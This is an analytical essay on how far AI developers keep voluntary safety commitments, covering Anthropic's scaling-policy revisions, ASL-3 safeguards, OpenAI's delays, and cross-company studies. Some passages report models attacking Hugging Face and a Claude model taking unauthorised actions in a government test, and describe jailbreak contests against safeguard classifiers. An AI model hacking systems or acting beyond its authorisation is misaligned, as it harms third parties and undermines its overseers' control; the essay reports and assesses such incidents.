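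Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more willing to consider stricter rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment but disputed the claim about voluntary promises, saying that Anthropic had meant them to become a model for regulation. Dismissing critics and recruiting staff both depended on people believing that the commitment to pause was real, and Anthropic kept those benefits after it changed the policy.

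Karnofsky has been more consistent. Even Habryka credits him with describing the policy as a weaker commitment all along. In 2026 Karnofsky complained that people treated the first version as a "sacred cow", and said he would have wanted a far less ambitious one if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

Anthropic published its revised commitment on the day it took effect and explained the change at length. At that point, it had not declared any model to be over the thresholds that could have forced a pause. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but still considers the promise broken because people had relied on it.

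The timing was better than in May 2025, but by less than it seems. Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025, a year before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its two thresholds for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed that threshold and the attached requirement to show how Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of what that requirement had covered.

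### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause even when not required to. It now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which partly answers the complaint that the company judges itself. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

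The July version, 3.4, made Anthropic's commitments stricter in some ways and looser in others. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in its public Risk Reports. But it has to share the fully unredacted reports with only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. It also changed the threshold for automated research for the second time. It will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

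Anthropic has published the new documents as promised. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August discusses unreleased models as well as public ones. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of its goals in October, almost three months early, by developing an automated method of attacking its own safeguards that could match the outsiders it pays to find flaws. This is modest evidence for Karnofsky's theory that staff work harder towards a target that is ambitious but achievable, though Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

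In November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced a delay. According to TechCrunch, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), the company put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. A delay in training would normally delay the release too, so both may be describing the same decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

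Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down "by a significant amount" because of a policy like this. Six weeks may not be significant in his sense, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. Whether this delay qualifies depends on how long it lasts.

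### What a careful reader could have foreseen

Thirteen months after the 2023 policy, a commercial rival's actions could release Anthropic from its promise to pause. Someone who had studied only the exceptions in the 2023 policy would naturally have concluded that this could never happen, because the emergency clause was about rogue states and the footnote rejected comparisons with other companies' models.

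Other evidence gave better clues about whether Anthropic would pause. Its board could change any rule, and the company had not said what ASL-4 would require. METR, which had advised Anthropic on the policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals, suggested in 2023 that developers allow themselves to continue if others became unacceptably reckless and every other remedy had been tried. In the exchange recorded in *The security conditions could trigger a pause all on their own*, one participant doubted that the policy would ever stop Anthropic, because the company could "just implement their checklist of security requirements and then go ahead". This was a good forecast for ASL-3, but it could not settle what would happen at ASL-4, which had no checklist.

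Under a clause in Anthropic's policy from October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards because of a competitor. Readers would have expected a rival to cross a threshold first, and Anthropic then to acknowledge the danger publicly, lower its safeguards and lobby for regulation. Anthropic removed the commitment before any of this had happened, though it eventually gave competition as the reason, as the clause had suggested.

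People who knew the text well could also forecast badly. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero.

A forecast based on incentives alone would have correctly predicted that Anthropic would not promise to stop for years while its rivals continued. It would have been less accurate about the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 although it could not show that the model needed them. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. Anthropic had described those safeguards in detail in 2023 and later found them practical to implement. Readers in 2023 could have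 seen that its ASL-4 promises were different, because they concerned a standard that Anthropic had not written and whose demands it could not estimate.

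## Cases in which a developer accepted delay or cost

A list of broken promises cannot show how often developers keep their promises. Suppose one company broke three commitments out of thirty and another broke three out of four. A history of their failures would list three for each, so the two would look equally unreliable. Failures are also easier to find, because an employee may leak that the company skipped a review but has little reason to leak that a review took place on time.

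Most of the evidence of restraint comes from companies that want credit for their sacrifices, so it is biased toward overstating them. A delay or an expensive safeguard is good evidence of an effective commitment only if the commitment caused it, the sacrifice was substantial, and rivals were close enough to benefit.

| Case | Did a published commitment cause it? | Cost to the company | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
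| Anthropic withholds Claude, 2022 | No | Perhaps the lead in consumer chatbots | Close |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025 | Largely | Close to 5% of the cost of running some models | Close |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, July 2025 | Probably | Unknown | Close |
| OpenAI delays its open-weight model, July 2025 | Partly at most | About three weeks | Close |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | Partly | Two weeks for some training, longer for its largest run | Close, but Anthropic paused too |

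### The chatbot Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, when the company had about 50 employees. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company chose to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". Anthropic began releasing Claude once the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a related reason, telling TIME that he wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems (Perrigo, *Inside Anthropic*). He made the decision in the summer, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said the decision had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo put the likely cost at billions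 of dollars.

Those estimates benefit from hindsight. In summer 2022 nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, and a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users even if it had launched first. Anthropic gave up a chance of great success, which was a real sacrifice, but a smaller one than giving up the success ChatGPT actually had. It also gained a reputation that helps a company recruit. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety above money.

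Money may have influenced when Anthropic stopped holding Claude back. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled that Claude's limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency company that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and about a month before Google invested. This timing is suggestive, but it can't explain why Anthropic began holding Claude back months before FTX collapsed.

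Whether the decision slowed the race is less clear, because OpenAI heard about Claude anyway. OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Inside Retail reports that in mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's project led Sam Altman to order a chatbot as quickly as possible. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* also reports that some OpenAI executives feared a rival would upstage them. They had staff update an unreleased chatbot based on an older model, and ChatGPT was ready 13 days later.

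Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months from Anthropic's decision. That is plausible if Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude in the summer. But compared with never building Claude, building it may have started the race about three months earlier, because a rival can react to a product it has only heard about.

No published commitment required Anthropic to delay its release. Its first safety framework was a year away, and rivals were close, since OpenAI was already giving outside experts six months to test GPT-4 and Google was holding back LaMDA. The case shows that a company can restrain itself to its own disadvantage without having promised to. But Amodei's reason for waiting was to avoid starting a race, and it no longer applied once another company had started one. Amodei said Anthropic then concluded, "So now we can release our model."

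### Whether Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier

Some people who knew Anthropic thought its restraint in 2022 was a lasting policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The writer Gwern, who had discussed the subject with Amodei in October 2022, remembered a similar policy, under which Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only the second-best, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard before catching up.

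In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and described its largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Critics saw the release as a broken promise. One argued in the discussion *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* that Anthropic had misled people, either by pushing the frontier after implying that it would not or by wrongly advertising Claude 3 as better than its rivals.

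Claude 3 Opus's benchmark lead was smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggested. Anthropic's main comparison was mostly with the original GPT-4, then a year old. A participant in the discussion found that a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had scores. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 model. Opus probably led on a set of graduate-level science questions, though nobody had tested GPT-4 Turbo on them. Claude 3 may therefore have advanced the frontier slightly, which a promise not to advance it "meaningfully" would arguably have allowed.

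An Anthropic employee denied that there had been any such promise. Before joining, the employee had understood the company's strategy to be to "think carefully about when to do releases", and later to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy limited Anthropic to models it could make safe, but did not require it to stay behind other developers. Critics also cited a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern replied that a company could train such a model without releasing it. That is possible, but investors would have had little reason to expect Anthropic not to sell its best product.

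Nobody in the discussion found a public statement in which Anthropic promised not to advance the state of the art. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the idea as Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" and "not a hard public commitment", but criticises the company for still not clarifying its position in June 2024. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of inconsistencies compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the idea as a plain statement by Anthropic and contrasts it with the announcement that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence". The announcement is well documented, but the list overstates what Anthropic had said in public about not advancing the state of the art.

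Two well-informed people independently thought that Amodei had described a policy of holding back, and Anthropic benefited from that belief while it lasted. Anthropic never made such a promise in writing, so it did not break a written one. Forecasts of Anthropic's releases based on that belief would have been right about the first two generations of Claude and wrong about the third. The policy Anthropic published in September 2023 was a better guide, because it contained no rule about rivals' products.

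### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

A written commitment played a much larger part in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the policy then in force required these safeguards if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, which in this case concerned helping people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones.

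Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, but expected a successor to come close, so it began preparing the safeguards early. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons tests, including virus-acquisition tasks, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called the decision to activate them precautionary because the company could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections.

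Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that when the company could not exclude the risk, it wanted to "bias towards caution". Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, also reports a trial in which novices planning a biological weapon did significantly better with Opus 4 without safeguards than with Google search or older models. Anthropic presented its caution as a choice, but under its own rule uncertainty was a sufficient reason to act. The rule provided the buffer that the Carnegie Endowment had recommended for if-then commitments, and the buffer worked as intended in this case.

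#### What Anthropic built

The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. To train them, Anthropic wrote rules that sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, possibly legitimate but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless. It then had an AI model generate examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also used slower monitors to look for attacks that had got through, paid outsiders to find flaws, and exempted some organisations it had vetted.

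The classifiers mainly had to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that worked once would not be enough. In a public contest with an earlier version, 339 people got a dangerous answer to the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours each. The released classifiers were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that they might be easier to defeat.

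Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Staff who needed access to the weights had to get a second person's approval, which expired after a limited time. Another control limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The weights are very large files, so stealing them over a slow connection would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could raise an alarm. Anthropic described this control as preliminary. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5–10% range it had anticipated in its policy.

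Anthropic decided for itself how much protection was enough. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that a stricter reading was possible. It rejected that reading partly because the measures might have "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Weighing costs against benefits is sensible, since no safeguard is perfect, but it also helped make the commitment easier to meet. The change Anthropic had made to its security footnote eight days before the release had the same effect.

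#### Who paid for the safeguards

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that the classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. He wrote that this cut into Anthropic's profit margins, and that rivals could save money by removing their own classifiers. The classifiers also sometimes block users' legitimate questions about biology, which Anthropic tried to limit. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said while the company was finishing the safeguards.

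Safeguards became more disruptive for users as the models improved. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, including harmless ones from biologists, doctors and patients. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that developing more precise classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic made changes that reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests, but Fable 5 still could not do professional biology research.

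There is no sign that the safeguards delayed Opus 4, and in February 2026 Anthropic said their costs to the company had been "reasonable". Even so, this case is the best evidence for the value of a written commitment. Anthropic had described the protections in advance, they cost money, and rivals were close enough to take customers. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that its own models were close to posing the same danger. Commercial pressure also helped, because the policy gave everyone who wanted the launch a reason to help build the safeguards.

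### OpenAI's precautions in 2025

OpenAI applied similar reasoning two months later. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as having High capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards anyway, including monitors that ran while people used the product. The framework required safeguards for High models, so it probably influenced what OpenAI built. But Anthropic had already released a model with comparable protections, which made it less commercially risky for OpenAI to do the same.

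On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone could download, which had been planned for the following week. He said the company needed more time for safety tests and noted that it could not take the weights back once they were public. He had already postponed the model in June, but because of an unexpected research result, so only the July delay counts as restraint on safety grounds.

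OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. It had trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version did not reach the High threshold. The framework called for considering this kind of fine-tuning before a release of weights, but it did not set a date or prescribe a delay. OpenAI faced competition from Chinese developers, who were already giving away strong models. Still, delaying a free product by three weeks was a modest sacrifice, and much less important than a check that OpenAI could not perform after the release.

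### The training pause of 2026

OpenAI accepted its most expensive delays after its own models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It immediately stopped models in its research clusters from working on tasks in which they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

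OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a substantial expense for a company short of chips, though the monitoring also protects OpenAI's own systems.

The pause had a smaller effect on OpenAI's products. Altman said the company still expected to "ship great models soon" and that the pause affected "further out releases", according to The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September despite the delays.

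The Preparedness Framework partly explains OpenAI's delay of Astra, because the model might have triggered the framework's rule for Critical models. But OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the framework, and it took its first measures after the attack, before it had judged that Astra might be Critical. A company whose models have just broken into another business has strong legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix its systems, whatever it has promised. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that, according to one outside executive, OpenAI's researchers were worried because the problem was apparently more widespread than they had first thought.

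Anthropic, a close rival of OpenAI, paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. If the pauses overlapped, neither company lost much ground to the other. There is no public evidence that they coordinated, and OpenAI may not have known that Anthropic had paused.

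Both companies were also reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars, and investors might punish another attack more than a delay. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow development. Roon, the OpenAI employee who had defended its alignment work, welcomed the result but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

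## Studies of many companies, and rival explanations

Three groups of researchers have compared many AI companies' safety promises or practices. Their scores show which kinds of promises companies tend to neglect, but none of the groups directly measured what a company does when keeping a promise would help a rival.

### Evidence on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers working separately agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

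The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because Palantir, a data-analysis company, gets zero in the first count and full marks in the second. Both averages probably reflect how little companies disclose more than how secure their weights are, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all.

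The results on public reporting are more revealing, because on this point the companies had promised to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. This is roughly what we would expect if companies mostly keep the parts of a promise that suit their business.

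Wang and colleagues left out leaks and news reports so that every company could control its own score. This was fair to the companies, but it excluded most of the evidence about pressure. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming in the year it compressed its main tests of GPT-4o into a week, and it could not lose points for refusing computing power to the Superalignment team. The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

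### Scores for the safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, giving more weight to the important ones. Most of the criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

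These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, so the researchers also calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 54%. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest for governance (who decides, who advises and who checks), at 75% against 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for internal audits, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

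This result helps test the excuse that frameworks are weak because the science is young. Frameworks are understandably vague about the risk that an AI model will escape human control, because nobody yet knows how to calculate it. But banks and airlines have employed auditors for decades, so a company that leaves auditors out of its framework has decided either not to promise them or not to tell the public about them.

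The study measures whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or whether the company keeps it. A company that breaks a firm promise can therefore score higher than one that keeps a modest promise. The scores also leave out six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had agreed to publish a framework but had not done so. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, as the researchers disclose.

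Companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders might learn from these companies, but also that these companies may face less pressure to carry out their written commitments. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise to stop at a dangerous level without giving up anything.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

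The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The evidence included company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

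The reviewers' most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger. They also judged that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

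The Future of Life Institute campaigns for action on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. It describes the index as a way to put pressure on companies' reputations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral, which got an F, complained to Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls.

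This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pauses. Readers can check that finding by comparing two versions of a framework, and Anthropic openly says it dropped its promise. They cannot check how seven people arrived at a C+, especially as the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. "Weakened or voided" also covers very different changes, from one that Anthropic explained publicly at length to some that other companies barely discussed.

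| Company | Evidence of keeping the White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three columns. They may be the most careful companies, but all three methods also give credit for publishing, and these two publish a lot. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's framework before the company removed its commitment to pause, so the 34% score applies to an earlier version of the policy.

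Companies retreated from promises to pause while writing more safety frameworks than ever. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and describes this as an expansion of the industry's commitments. Commitments did expand in the sense that more companies now explain how they manage dangerous models, but fewer of the leading companies promise to pause.

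A study of conduct under pressure would need a different design. Researchers would have to choose a set of promises before knowing what happened to them and record every occasion on which a promise became hard to keep, including those when the company quietly kept the promise. They would then compare what the company did with a forecast made without considering the promise. These occasions are rare and companies seldom disclose them, which may be why nobody has done such a study.

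### Five explanations

Companies, critics and researchers have offered at least five explanations for weakened promises. Several can be true of the same company, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Companies relax when a rival threatens them and hold firm when rivals accept the same limits | Lapses when no rival was close |
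| Honest learning | Changes come early, with reasons, and tighten some rules | Changes that mostly loosen rules, just before the rules would apply |
| Loose wording | Companies keep precise promises more often than vague ones that would cost as much | Precise promises that fail just as often |
| Leadership and internal power | Conduct changes when different people gain control | The same conduct under very different leaders |
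| Political climate | Companies retreat together when governments lose interest and return when interest revives | Similar lapses while governments were asking for safety |

#### Competition

Google's release of Bard is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of competition. Google's principles stayed the same, but it became much more willing to release a chatbot after ChatGPT changed the threat to its business. Microsoft's unreviewed test in India is evidence against competition as the explanation, because it took place before the race to release chatbots had begun.

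Executives have spoken openly about the pressure. On 13 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (quoted in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, andreisavine). The remark is good evidence that he felt the pressure but weaker evidence that the pressure caused the change, which Holden Karnofsky had been advocating for a year.

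Competition also doesn't easily explain why the companies that face the most of it have the best scores. Those companies may score well because they attract more scrutiny and have more staff to write reports. But if competition were the only factor, xAI and Anthropic should behave more alike than they do.

#### Honest learning

A company correcting its mistakes should sometimes find that a rule was too lenient. OpenAI tightened a rule in 2025 when it made its critical threshold for hacking easier to reach. Anthropic also seems to have learned from experience when it decided to test less often but more thoroughly.

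xAI's revision is harder to defend on these grounds. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The thresholds may have been badly chosen, but xAI would have been more convincing if it had said so before its own model crossed them.

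Dated internal records would help settle such cases by showing whether staff had criticised a threshold before any model came near it.

#### Loose wording

If the two researchers who scored the White House commitments disagreed on a quarter of the answers, companies could also have disagreed in good faith about what they had promised. This explanation fits the late model cards, since no text set a deadline for them, better than it fits OpenAI's computing pledge, which specified a percentage and a time period.

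Vague wording can be deliberate, though. Companies write their own frameworks, and a company that expects competitive pressure can leave itself room to respond. Competition would then be the underlying cause, and the wording only the means. To tell whether this happened, researchers would need to see earlier drafts and learn who removed any firm language.

#### Leadership and internal power

A safety commitment needs someone inside the company who can enforce it. The Superalignment team's troubles reportedly grew after Ilya Sutskever lost his influence. At Google, the executives who decided on Bard outranked the reviewers who wanted to block it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Most of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues studied do not name an executive responsible for risk.

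The resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, is suggestive but hard to interpret. Sharma wrote in a public letter in February 2026 of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", andreisavine reports. This could describe either weak leadership or good leaders under heavy pressure.

The ideal comparison would be a company whose leaders changed while its market stayed the same. OpenAI's board crisis in late 2023 comes close, but competition was also intensifying then, so either the change in leadership or the competition could have caused any later change in the company's conduct.

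#### Political climate

The missing safety reports in 2025 coincided with a change in politics, which may have made such lapses less risky for developers. But that change cannot have caused the earlier lapses, because Microsoft's test in India, the release of Bard, the shortage of computing power for Superalignment and the hurried tests of GPT-4o all took place under President Biden, whose administration was collecting safety promises for part of that time.

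American policy shifted again in 2026. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying shortened it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports criticism of the government for leaving its new oversight voluntary.

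If companies weakened their promises mainly because the government stopped caring, they should strengthen them as it starts to care again. The reported lobbying complicates this test. If AI companies were behind it, they partly created the political climate, so it isn't a separate cause.

#### Whether the promises were sincere

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic had no high standards to abandon. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She also thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that present chatbots do.

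Anthropic adopted safeguards for Claude Opus 4 that cost money and annoyed customers, which counts against the strongest version of Khlaaf's view, that the company's promises were only marketing. But the commitment to pause did help Anthropic recruit staff and answer critics, and the company never had to pause under the policy.

These cases probably cannot show how much each cause contributed, because competition, the models' abilities and American politics all changed at once between 2022 and 2026. Rost (2026) faced a similar problem when comparing six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost describes companies' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design of the six, but warns that six cases are too few to show whether the commitments work badly because of that design or because the AI systems are so capable.

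### Cheap and costly signals

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can ask how much its promise reveals about them. Economists and scholars of international relations use the term "signal" for an action that conveys information about someone's intentions. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI. Helen Toner, one of its authors, was also an OpenAI director at the time.

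CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. It describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands** means making a commitment in front of an audience that will punish a retreat. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was an attempt at this.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start, as when a company builds expensive facilities for testing its models.
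- **Installment costs** fall due over time. Anthropic's classifiers are an example, since the company pays to run them every time a customer uses a protected model.
- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the sender can earn them back later. A company might spend heavily on making its models easier to understand, then save money because it can find faults faster.

A costly act, such as delaying a profitable product, is better evidence than a public statement that a company will keep a safety promise under pressure. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 companies would keep a certain promise and 100 would not, and nobody can tell them apart. Making a public statement is easy, so 90 of the reliable companies and 80 of the unreliable ones do it. Only 60 of the reliable companies and 10 of the unreliable ones take the costly act.

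| What an outsider sees | Reliable companies | Unreliable companies | Chance that the company is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes the statement | 90 | 80 | 90 ÷ 170 = 53% |
| It does not make the statement | 10 | 20 | 10 ÷ 30 = 33% |
| It takes the costly act | 60 | 10 | 60 ÷ 70 = 86% |
| It does not take the costly act | 40 | 90 | 40 ÷ 130 = 31% |

The same answer comes from multiplying odds. The outsider starts at even odds (1 to 1). The statement multiplies those odds by 90/80, giving 1.125 to 1, or about 53%. The costly act instead multiplies the starting odds by 60/10, giving 6 to 1, or about 86%. Only the ratio between the two groups matters, so if every company made the statement, the outsider would learn nothing from it.

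In this example, a company's refusal to make the statement is more informative than the statement itself, because refusing lowers the chance by 17 points and making it raises the chance by only three. Real voluntary commitments may work similarly. The 16 companies that signed had scores between 13% and 83%, so their signatures did little to distinguish them, but outsiders would have had reason to worry about a leading developer that refused to sign.

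An expensive act may be a poor signal of a company's reliability, because unreliable companies may have the same reasons to do it. Any developer would spend money to stop a rival from stealing its model, so a large security budget is weak evidence of how the company would treat the public. Delaying a launch is stronger evidence, because a company that cares only about profit would rarely do it.

CSET's paper cites Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as an example of a costly signal. It probably was one, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic would do once the race had started.

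A weakness of tying hands is that it relies on the audience to punish a broken commitment. Anthropic drew considerable criticism when it dropped its commitment to pause, but there is little public evidence that it lost customers or investors as a result. The punishment also gets milder as more companies weaken their pledges. Critics of the first company to do so can point to rivals that have kept theirs, but a fifth would hardly stand out.

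### Offers to slow down together

Anthropic dropped its commitment largely because it did not think one company should pause alone. This is a form of the competition explanation known as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down but none wants to go first.

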